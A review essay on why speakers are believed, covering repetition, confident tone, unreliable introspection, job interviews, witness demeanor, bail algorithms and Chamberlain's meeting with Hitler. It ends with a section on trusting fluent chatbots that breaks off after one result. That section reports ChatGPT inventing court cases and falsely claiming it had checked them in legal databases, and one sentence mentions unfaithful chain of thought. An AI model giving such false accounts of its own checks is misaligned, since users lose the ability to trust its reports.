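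In 2000, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh tested whether rhyme makes a saying seem more accurate. They showed people unfamiliar rhyming sayings such as "woes unite foes", or reworded versions such as "woes unite enemies", which mean the same thing but don't rhyme. People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behavior. The difference shrank when the researchers told people to separate what a saying claimed from how poetic it was.

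Most of the evidence, however, comes from studies of repetition. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then later judge a list that mixes some of those statements with new ones. On average they rate the repeated statements as truer, which is called the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies showing little or no effect were missing, which would make the effect look larger than it is. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow bell curves, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time. The effect was similar for true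 and false statements.

The effect depended heavily on what people did when they first encountered a statement. It was 0.42 among those doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was, but only 0.10 among those who judged whether it was true, which is too uncertain to rule out zero. The protection from judging truth seems to fade after about two days. Longer first exposure seemed to strengthen the effect, though less reliably. Warning people that some statements might be false made no clear difference. When people received signs during the first exposure that particular statements were false, the effect reversed slightly, to −0.18, and they trusted those statements less than new ones. Feedback that a statement was false seemed to work much better than a simple "false" label, but only a few results support that comparison.

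A listener might therefore do better to ask "Is that true?" when a claim first comes up than at the end of a long conversation, when the speaker may have repeated it several times and it sounds familiar. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments mostly used trivia rather than persuasive talk.

Ye and colleagues discuss two explanations for why repeating a statement makes it seem more true. On the fluency account, a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Researchers have supported this account by reversing the effect, which they did by getting people to associate fluency with falsehood. On the referential account, repetition strengthens the connections in memory between the things a statement mentions, so the statement seems to fit together better. This would explain why repeating the same words in statements with conflicting meanings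 doesn't produce the effect. The two accounts are compatible, but the second gives less reason to expect a pleasant voice to have the same effect as repetition, because a pleasant voice might make a sentence easier to hear without strengthening those connections.

Giving more credence to repeated claims may also be more reasonable than the word "illusory" suggests. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which doing so makes people's beliefs more accurate, provided that the source is credible but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent. A listener who began undecided should be 80% confident after hearing an answer once and 94% confident after hearing the same answer again. This holds only if the source works out the answer afresh each time, so a salesman who repeats a line from his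 script gives the listener no further evidence.

### When confidence works against the speaker

A confident voice can also make people listen more carefully, which hurts speakers whose arguments are weak. Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024) recorded speakers arguing for a policy and digitally raised or lowered the pitch of the last word in some of the sentences. Listeners thought speakers were more confident when the pitch fell, as in a statement, than when it rose, which sounds more like a question. Some listeners heard strong arguments, such as that a junk food tax would pay for a number of healthy lifestyle programs. Others heard weak ones, such as that it would partly pay for programs for a small number of people. The table below shows how much more favorably listeners rated the policy after strong arguments than after weak ones, on a seven-point scale.

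| Listeners | Advantage of strong arguments, falling pitch | Advantage of strong arguments, rising pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 277 students in Spain | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 321 students in Canada | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| UK online workers, pitch changed in 75% of sentences | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| UK online workers, pitch changed in 25% of sentences | 0.39 | 0.67 |

In the first three rows, the quality of the arguments mattered more when the speaker sounded confident. The Canadian students also listed their thoughts afterwards, and those who had heard falling pitch listed more thoughts about the arguments and fewer irrelevant thoughts. Falling pitch made weak arguments significantly less persuasive only in that experiment. In the others, it did not make them more persuasive. Vaughan-Johnston et al. did not register their plans in advance. The effect was not significant in a further study that they left unpublished,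 but the combined results still supported it.

They also designed the experiments so that listeners were moderately interested in the topic. Earlier research had found that a confident voice simply made people more favorable when they were distracted, but influenced their thoughts about the message when they were paying close attention. The listeners also had to be able to recognize a weak argument, which most people can do when the topic is a junk food tax. Someone hearing two engineers disagree about a bridge may listen more closely to the confident one and still not notice the flaws in their argument.

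Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective listeners, who tend to think a question through before settling on an answer, prefer moderate confidence to high confidence. This seems sensible when a question has no certain answer, because an adviser who claims to be certain has probably overlooked something.

Speakers who claim too much can lose trust when they turn out to be wrong. In experiments that Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues published in 2007, people judged two witnesses, one who was sure of everything and one who was sure of some details but not others. At first they found the witness who was sure of everything more credible. They found the other more credible after learning that each had got a detail wrong, and that the second witness had been unsure of that detail. Pozzi and Mazzarella, who study the same loss of trust, argue that the speaker's evidence matters too, because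 a person who had good grounds for being sure has a better excuse for a mistake than one who was guessing.

This penalty seems to apply more to words than to tone. Van Zant and Berger cite experiments in which people discounted confident words from a speaker they knew to be biased, but were still influenced by the speaker's confident manner. Tenney and other colleagues suggested in 2018 that people give speakers with a confident manner the benefit of the doubt, because it is hard to prove that someone's manner was too confident. A client can quote an adviser who wrongly said "I'm 100% certain," but an adviser who only sounded certain can deny having promised anything.

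Even for words, the correction works only if listeners find out who was right. Pulford and colleagues cite research in which people presumed that confident speakers were accurate until feedback showed otherwise. A single conversation seldom provides such feedback, and a little of it can be misleading. An adviser who always sounds certain but is right only 70% of the time will still get three claims in a row right about a third of the time. A client who checks all three claims will then have more reason to trust the adviser's confidence.

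## Experiments on whether speakers know their own reasons

People can be sincere and still wrong about why they did something, so a listener who could detect every lie would not always learn their real reasons. A manager, for example, may honestly give the wrong reason for rejecting an applicant. Experimenters can catch this kind of mistake by changing something that might affect people's choices and then asking them to explain what they chose. If the change alters the choices and nobody mentions what was changed, the explanations are missing at least one real cause.

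### Explaining a choice after making it

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 passersby chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

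In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which could prompt a particular answer later. The pair "ocean" and "moon", for example, made students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the prompts doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. Some of them may have been right, because about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it without the prompt. The study shows that the students as a group left out a real influence, but it can't identify which of them were wrong.

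People also named influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on how much the scene moved students, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted it would have increased the impact for them too.

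Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a reaction like theirs, not by remembering what did. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may just have reasoned that people enjoy parties when they like the guests, and then checked that their worst enemies weren't there. This would explain why people give reasons so easily. They can fluently say why they like someone, but when asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name, they tend to say that it just came to them. Nisbett and Wilson also suggest that people feel sure of a reason when it is noticeable and plausible and there are few alternatives. If so, a speaker could be very confident of a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

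### Comparing speakers with outsiders

If people work out their own reasons from general knowledge, an outsider with the same knowledge should identify those reasons equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a file on an applicant for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it mentioned excellent academic results, whether it mentioned a spilled cup of coffee, whether it mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant in four ways and said how much each factor had influenced them. Outsiders, who never saw the file, guessed how much each factor would influence such a rating.

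| What readers judged | Correlation between readers' reports and actual influence | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be with clients | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were right about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual influences. The outsiders could guess well because it is common knowledge that academic results affect how intelligent someone seems. On the other three judgments, readers and outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people's explanations must be more accurate than an outsider's, not just correct, to show that people can observe their own reasons.

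The low correlations in the table are very uncertain because each comes from only five factors. A correlation of 0.14 is then compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. The close agreement with outsiders is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in all four judgments. Nisbett and Wilson also say they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people turned out to be no better. So their studies show that sincere explanations can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens in everyday life. Researchers can run similar tests on language models, and Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, liken a model's unfaithful chain of thought to these human errors.

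### Reasons for choices that people never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

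Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they claimed afterwards to have noticed are included. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more when the two women looked less alike. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed one.

Most participants went on to explain why they preferred a face they had just rejected. A few of their reasons could only have come from the wrong photograph, such as the woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others must have come from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and those the same people gave for their real choices, so a listener could not have used conviction or detail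 to tell them apart.

The similarity doesn't prove that people also make up the reasons for their real choices, a possibility Johansson and colleagues mention as a radical reading of their results. A person might remember a real reason when there is one and improvise when there isn't, and sound the same both times. The choice also had no consequences. Someone who had spent months choosing a house would notice if they were given a different one.

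A patient who had undergone brain surgery also made up a reason for his own choice. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then picked related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half of the brain controls. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. The main objection to generalizing from this case is that the surgery had kept the information about the snow from reaching the half of his brain that spoke, and people with intact brains may not have such gaps.

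Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues reported something similar for moral opinions in 2000. They told students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two kinds of contraception and no bad effects. Many students still called it wrong after running out of reasons, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. He concluded that people often reach a moral verdict by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. But in 2015 Edward Royzman and his colleagues found that many people didn't believe the act was harmless, so they did have a reason, which the interviewer had refused to accept.

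### Asking at a better time and in a better way

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980) reply that Nisbett and Wilson asked the wrong questions. They argue that people can reliably report what they are paying attention to at the moment, because it is in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud can state each intermediate result. People can't report steps that never reached their attention, such as how they recognize a face, or steps that have become automatic with practice. When asked about something they didn't attend to or no longer remember, they have to infer an answer.

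People couldn't have answered many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review from memory. In one experiment, the interviewer told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. They couldn't have remembered the answer, because they weren't comparing themselves with another group while taking the shocks. Other questions were hypothetical. For example, students who had read the Updike scene with a passage removed had to say how that passage would have affected them. Ericsson and Simon also point out that people rarely search their memories thoroughly if they can produce a sensible answer more easily.

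Reports made at the time of a decision have been much more accurate. Ericsson and Simon cite a study by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell in which people stated a rule for sorting cards before placing each one, then put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, people can sort cards by a stated rule entirely in words, whereas liking a person involves more than words. Listeners in ordinary conversation also usually hear a speaker's reasons long after the decision.

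Guided questioning may recover some of what people would otherwise overlook. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students. After some choices, the interviewer handed back the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked questions such as what the student had looked at first and what had happened next, but never asked "why". Students detected 80% of swaps after these interviews, compared with 33% when they only had to explain their choice.

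The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped, but Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the questions could not have revealed this because they contained no hints about the faces. A bigger problem is that the groups also differed in when they saw the wrong photograph. The interviewed students described their choice from memory before seeing it, while the others had it in front of them when they started to explain. Looking at the wrong face may have interfered with the second group's memory of the right one. Noticing a swap also only requires remembering which face one chose, so a student could notice it and still be wrong about what made the chosen face attractive.

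*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further in defending introspection, arguing that the stocking survey tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. A shopper might accurately report comparing the fabrics and settling on the last pair, without knowing that its position had led them to choose it. That is a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a listener predict the shopper's next choice, which depends on the causes.

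The best evidence against the pessimistic view comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with each person's answers. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of movies. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which made the question easy, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly.

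Morris and colleagues also showed the choices to other people and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. The people who had made the choices were more accurate than these observers, so they passed the test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They knew less about how they had chosen, such as whether they had used a particular shortcut, since their answers were only weakly related to what the choices revealed. All nine attributes were in plain view and sensible reasons to choose a home or a movie, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's participants did worst with influences that nobody would think of, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Both results could be right, because people may know how they weighed the things they considered but not what else affected them.

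### Self-deception as an aid to persuasion

Speakers may also benefit from being wrong about themselves. In 2011 the psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A salesman who has convinced himself that an expensive car suits the customer doesn't have to keep track of two stories or control his nerves, and if the customer later complains, he can honestly say that he meant well.

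If the main benefit of self-deception is hiding the signs of lying, it seems too small to explain much. Bond and DePaulo's judges doubted lies only eight percentage points more often than truths, so a liar who came to believe the lie and seemed exactly like an honest person would gain little. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that people detect lies better in real life than in these experiments, because the experiments used trivial lies and gave listeners little chance to ask questions.

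The hypothesis has more support if self-deception works by making people more confident. In 2012 Cameron Anderson and his colleagues reported that people who overestimated their own ability seemed more competent to others in their group and gained higher status. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the causal claim in 2019, in two experiments with 688 participants. After a difficult test, they told half the participants that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those participants became more overconfident, even in estimates they gave privately. Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave participants imprecise feedback on their scores, which raised some people's confidence at random, and those people were more persuasive face to face.

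This is good evidence that people talk themselves into confidence when they stand to gain from it, and that the confidence helps them persuade others. It doesn't show that self-deception evolved for this purpose. The participants were judging their own test performance, and people may not deceive themselves about their motives in the same way. But Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi found a similar effect on opinions at international debating competitions, which assign speakers to one side of a question at random. The debaters' beliefs about the relevant facts shifted towards the side they had to defend. An advocate's sincere conviction may therefore result from the job, and a listener who correctly detects it has learned little about whether the advocate is right.

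### Questions that people can answer about themselves

Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about themselves that observers don't, including their sensations, feelings, plans and past experiences, and what they are paying attention to. A manager can say whether she likes an applicant and whether she intends to make an offer. If a colleague asks her right away what she was thinking as she read the application, her answer should be fairly reliable, though incomplete. She can probably also say how much weight she gave experience or qualifications, particularly if she was following a rule she had learned. Nisbett and Wilson expect university admissions officers and car mechanics to be reasonably accurate because they follow such rules, although anyone else who knew the rules could give the same answer.

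She is much less reliable about whether the applicant's accent or place in the day's schedule affected her, or whether she would have hired the same person with a different name. She may never have noticed such influences, and they don't seem like plausible reasons for rejecting anyone. If she says they made no difference, she may be sincere. Her employer could learn more by comparing her decisions about many similar applicants.

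## Evidence from job interviews, courts and diplomacy

Employers, judges and heads of government often decide how far to trust someone after talking to them, with much more at stake than in a laboratory study. Some of these decisions leave records, so researchers can compare an interviewer's ratings with how the new employees later performed, or a judge's decision to release a defendant with whether the defendant came back to court.

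### How well job interviews predict performance

In an unstructured interview, interviewers ask each applicant whatever seems useful, while in a structured one they ask every applicant the same prepared questions and usually score the answers on a set scale. An interview's validity is the correlation between its ratings and later job performance.

For years, the standard figures for the validity of job interviews, meaning the correlation between interview ratings and job performance, came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. It gave 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered these to 0.42 and 0.19. With the revised figures, if ratings and performance follow bell curves, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better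 worker about 64% of the time after structured interviews and 56% after unstructured ones.

These are averages, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) stresses that validity varies widely between settings. In roughly the worst tenth of settings, unstructured interviews have no predictive validity. Structured interviews in the worst tenth have a validity of 0.18 or less, so at best they do about as well as an average unstructured interview.

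The figures fell partly because of a dispute about a statistical correction. Employers only see how the people they hired perform. If they hired those who interviewed best, the new employees will have similar interview ratings, which weakens the correlation between ratings and performance. A correlation of 0.42 among all applicants would fall to about 0.21 among those hired if the employer took the top fifth. Researchers therefore adjust their results upwards. But about 80% of the studies in these summaries tested people who already had the job and had usually been hired some other way, so their correlations had probably shrunk very little. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier summaries wrongly applied the large adjustment to these studies too.

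Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that this argument is mainly conceptual and needs evidence. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking of selection methods misleading because it corrects some figures but not others. Sackett and colleagues reply in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favor correcting whenever the necessary information exists, but that the original studies often lack information on how employers first selected the employees. The dispute matters most when comparing interviews with other methods, such as intelligence tests. Both the old and new figures rate structured interviews above unstructured ones. Even a validity of 0.38 would identify the better of two applicants only about 62% of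 the time.

Fluent applicants may do well in both structured and unstructured interviews. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, imagine a tax accountant who is technically excellent but seems distant, and who loses the job to a livelier, less capable rival. It is fair to assess how well a salesperson speaks, but assessing this in an accountant mostly adds error. Huffcutt and Murphy think that careful rating scales don't fully remove this error, though they don't estimate its size.

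### Interviewing people who answer at random

In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) investigated why people trust such interviews so much. Seventy-six Carnegie Mellon University students each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for a particular semester. Before the interviewers made their predictions, the researchers told them the student's previous average and said it was the best statistical predictor available.

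About a third of the interviewers could ask anything they liked. The others could only ask closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions. For 26 of them, the interviewee secretly began answering at random halfway through, using the first letters of the last two words of each question. The answer was yes if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you like hard classes?" would get a yes, and "Do you usually study alone?" would get a no.

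Some of the interviewees worried that these conversations would break down, but none of the conversations did. Interviewers rated from 1 to 4 how strongly they agreed that they had got valuable information. The average rating was 3.31 after partly random interviews, 3.00 after truthful answers to closed questions and 3.12 after open conversation, and the differences were not significant. The random answers did not make predictions significantly less accurate either.

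Predictions made after an interview correlated with students' actual grades at 0.31, while the previous grade average alone correlated at 0.65. When interviewers predicted the grades of a student they had not interviewed, the correlation was 0.61. Dana and colleagues explain the difference by dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to give less weight to good information.

The evidence that interviews did harm is weaker than the evidence that they didn't help. The first experiment had only seven sets of grades to predict, and a second found no harm, though the combined results still showed some. Dana and colleagues' 2012 manuscript describes the second experiment, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews. In half of the recordings, every answer was random. After learning this, the students had to say which kind they had seen. They judged 29 of the 32 truthful interviews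 to be genuine, but also 19 of the 32 random ones, so a judgment of "genuine" had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

Eloquence can't explain much of this, because people answering yes or no have little chance to be eloquent. The interviewers seem to have supplied the coherence themselves. Dana and colleagues point out that an interviewer who hears a surprising answer can adjust their impression to fit it, or keep asking questions until the answers fit the impression. They describe a woman who thought she was five minutes early for a panel interview. The panel believed she was 25 minutes late, admired her composure, and offered her the job on the spot. Nobody asked anything that would have revealed the misunderstanding.

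### Witnesses and their manner

Courts also rely on seeing people speak. Under the model instructions for federal civil juries in the western United States, jurors may consider a witness's manner while testifying, along with the witness's memory, any interest in the outcome and whether other evidence contradicts the testimony. Under California's instructions, jurors may consider how the witness looked, acted and spoke. Appeal courts defer to trial judges on credibility partly because those judges saw the witnesses.

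In 1991 the legal scholar Olin Guy Wellborn argued that psychological research gave this practice little support. Bond and DePaulo's synthesis has since strengthened his case, because people who saw and heard a speaker did little better than those who read a transcript. Unlike the participants in these experiments, jurors also hear cross-examination, see other evidence and discuss the case with one another. Those are reasons to value a trial as a whole, but they don't show that a witness's manner is informative. Jurors must often also decide whether a sincere witness is mistaken, such as when an eyewitness may have identified the wrong man.

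In *Separating the Wheat From the Chaff*, Burgoon (2019) is more hopeful about what jurors and judges can observe. She counts slow answers, speech errors and avoiding eye contact among the most reliable signs of deception available in a courtroom. Hartwig and Bond found no support for eye contact and only weak support for speech errors. Burgoon declares a link to a company that develops systems for assessing credibility. She accepts that an honest witness may look nervous and that a guilty one may have rehearsed. Her advice to compare a witness's prepared and unprepared remarks is more promising, but she reports no test of whether jurors can follow it.

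Some English judges have become skeptical of demeanor. In *SS (Sri Lanka)* in 2018, the Court of Appeal considered whether a long delay in writing an asylum decision had made the judge's view of the applicant's credibility unsafe. Lord Justice Leggatt wrote that demeanor is usually an unreliable guide to whether a witness is telling the truth, and that judges who give it much weight may be acting on prejudice. He thought it better to check whether the testimony is consistent with itself and with the other evidence. Model directions for English juries in sexual offence trials also warn that a witness's distress, or lack of it, is a poor guide to the truth.

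### Judges and bail

There is usually no way to check whether a jury believed the right witness. Bail decisions are easier to study because the judge is making a prediction, and records show whether it was right for defendants who are released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a computer program that predicted the same outcome. It estimated that decisions based on the program's predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

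In their 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues used data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their program estimated risk from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. "Crime" in the main results means failing to appear in court, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the program put in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

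The records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who heard similar cases because chance largely determined which judge was on duty. A strict judge should jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge would release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all the extra defendants they jailed from the riskiest 12%, but only a third came from that group. To estimate what would happen if the program also released people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to use the outcomes of similar defendants who had gone free. Their conclusions held even under fairly extreme assumptions about hidden differences between jailed and released defendants.

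The comparison can't show that seeing defendants misled the judges. The judges had the file and the defendant in front of them, whereas the program had only the data. The judges may have done worse because they weighed the criminal record badly, in which case seeing the defendant could even have helped them a little. To isolate the effect of seeing the defendant, an experimenter would have to give judges the same files with and without a hearing, and assign the cases at random.

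In a test that bears more closely on this question, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to predict what judges would decide from the recorded facts. Following its predictions would have worked better than the judges' actual decisions did. So whatever made judges depart from their usual practice did more harm than good on average. It may have been a defendant's clothes or expression, but it could also have been the judge's mood or something a lawyer said.

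### Chamberlain's judgment of Hitler

On 15 September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler at Berchtesgaden to discuss Hitler's claim to the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. They talked for three hours. The only other person in the room was Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt (Phillips, 2018, *Eighty years ago, Chamberlain's visit to Berchtesgaden starts a process*). A few days later, Chamberlain wrote to his sister Ida that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but had the impression that Hitler would keep his word. At Munich on 30 September, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland. German troops occupied Prague the following March.

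Chamberlain was badly wrong to trust Hitler's word, but Hitler may have told him some of the truth. *Die Verhandlungen Hitlers mit Chamberlain*, a German history of the negotiations, cites the diary of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who wrote that Hitler told Chamberlain he would not shrink from a world war. Five days after the meeting, Hitler told two Hungarian ministers much the same thing, adding that he was convinced Britain and France would not fight.

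It is also hard to tell how much the meeting changed. Nine days earlier, Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, had written to urge London to stop abusing Hitler and give him a chance to behave well (The National Archives, *Source 1c*). Chamberlain later told the House of Commons that Britain's alternatives that summer had included threatening war and standing aside (Hansard, 1938). He had decided to negotiate before he met Hitler. At Berchtesgaden he said that he had no objection in principle to separating the Sudeten Germans from Czechoslovakia (minutes in The National Archives, *Source 2c*). He badly wanted to avoid a war, and might have made the same concession to a man he distrusted.

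People remember Chamberlain's meeting with Hitler because it ended so badly, so it is a poor guide to how well leaders judge each other in person. A defender of personal judgment could cite Margaret Thatcher, who met Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1984, before he led the Soviet Union, and announced that they could do business together. To learn whether meetings help, a historian would need to compare predictions by many leaders, some who had met the person they were judging and some who had not, and check which came true. Chamberlain's mistake shows only that a long private conversation can leave an experienced politician with a false impression.

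### What the records leave out

An interviewer's own experience is also a biased sample. Suppose 70% of applicants would do a job well and the interviewer chooses among them by tossing a coin. About 70% of the people hired will still succeed, and the interviewer will probably never hear about the good applicants who went elsewhere. After years of these results, the interviewer could come to believe that they are good at judging people.

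Dana and colleagues report that in 1979 the Texas legislature required the medical school at Houston to admit 50 more applicants after it had made its choices. The school had rejected these applicants largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of their training and a further year of practice, they did not differ meaningfully from the others in dropout rates, grades, clinical work or honors. With only 50 of them, a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but the interviews had evidently not screened out many bad doctors.

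Even when outcomes are available, the way people measure them can make interviews look more accurate than they are. Employers often judge performance by a supervisor's ratings, and a lively employee may charm the supervisor as well as the interviewer. The interview's apparent success in predicting good work would then partly reflect how much the supervisor liked the employee.

### Reasons to meet in person

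Meeting someone can reveal a fact that isn't in their file. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken legs", because a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema will fail in the week he breaks his leg. Meehl argued that if people were good at spotting these exceptions, they would predict better than formulas do, and they generally don't. Dana and colleagues object that this argument treats all mistakes as equally serious. An interview that made ordinary predictions slightly worse could still be worthwhile if it reliably prevented a disastrous appointment. But they doubt that interviewers can do this without many false alarms.

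A few judges seem to learn something useful that isn't in the data. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a computer's risk score and could overrule it. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the score at the same release rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the score, and 10% did better. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the rest reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. A judge can learn about a defendant's drug treatment by asking, without reading the defendant's face.

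A meeting can also build commitment. Applicants who have met their future colleagues may be more likely to accept an offer, and they can find out whether they want the job. Dana and colleagues mention this benefit but warn that it has a drawback if the conversation also distorts the employer's choice. An employer could avoid most of that risk by choosing applicants based on work samples, records and structured questions, and holding the informal conversation after making the offer.

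## Experiments on trust in fluent AI chatbots

Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only the answer to go on, and the answer is usually well written. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2025) argues that the methods people use to decide whether to believe familiar sources fail with chatbots. Experiments support him on some points and suggest that he is too pessimistic on others.

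### Why familiar methods might fail

Magnus considers how someone can judge a claim they read online when they have no relationship with its source. The reader can ask whether the source is an authority, whether it writes like one, and whether the claim is plausible. The reader can also test the source on matters they already know about, or check whether other sources agree.

Writing style is useful evidence of what a person knows, because people who can write like physicists have usually picked up some physics while learning to. A large language model learns to produce text that resembles its training data, so it can sound like a physicist even when the physics is wrong. If its wrong answers are as polished as its right ones, polish has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it doesn't help a reader tell which answers are right.

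According to Magnus, plausibility only helps a reader reject absurd answers. It is better evidence when a claim comes from a person, because people usually indicate when they are guessing, whereas a chatbot may write guesses and facts in the same way. Testing a source on familiar matters works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. But when Magnus tested ChatGPT this way in 2023, it could answer well about a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and then badly about a related but obscure idea, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. In one answer, it listed the thesis's namesakes as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

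Asking the chatbot whether it is right doesn't solve the problem. Magnus gives the example of two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for submitting court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed they were in legal databases, which it had no way to consult.

Magnus's case against treating a chatbot as an authority is less convincing. He argues that a chatbot represents language rather than the world, so whatever it writes is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object to that label. Magnus himself believes an online shop that lists a product as out of stock, though the website has no concern for the truth either. He only needs it to be right most of the time, and training that rewards verified answers can make a chatbot right more often.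 AI has also produced results that are hard to explain as imitation of how people write. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a major problem in mathematics.

Magnus has a stronger case when he says that reliability varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and that it can change whenever a company updates its system. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a particular answer is right. Magnus also doubts that it helps much to ask several chatbots, or the same one several times. However, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list methods that sample several answers among the promising ways to estimate a model's uncertainty, although they say that reliable estimates remain difficult. Repeating a question may help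 because a chatbot that invents a court case may well invent a different one next time.

### Fluent, conversational and friendly answers

Radboud University reports that, in an experiment by its communication scientists, people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

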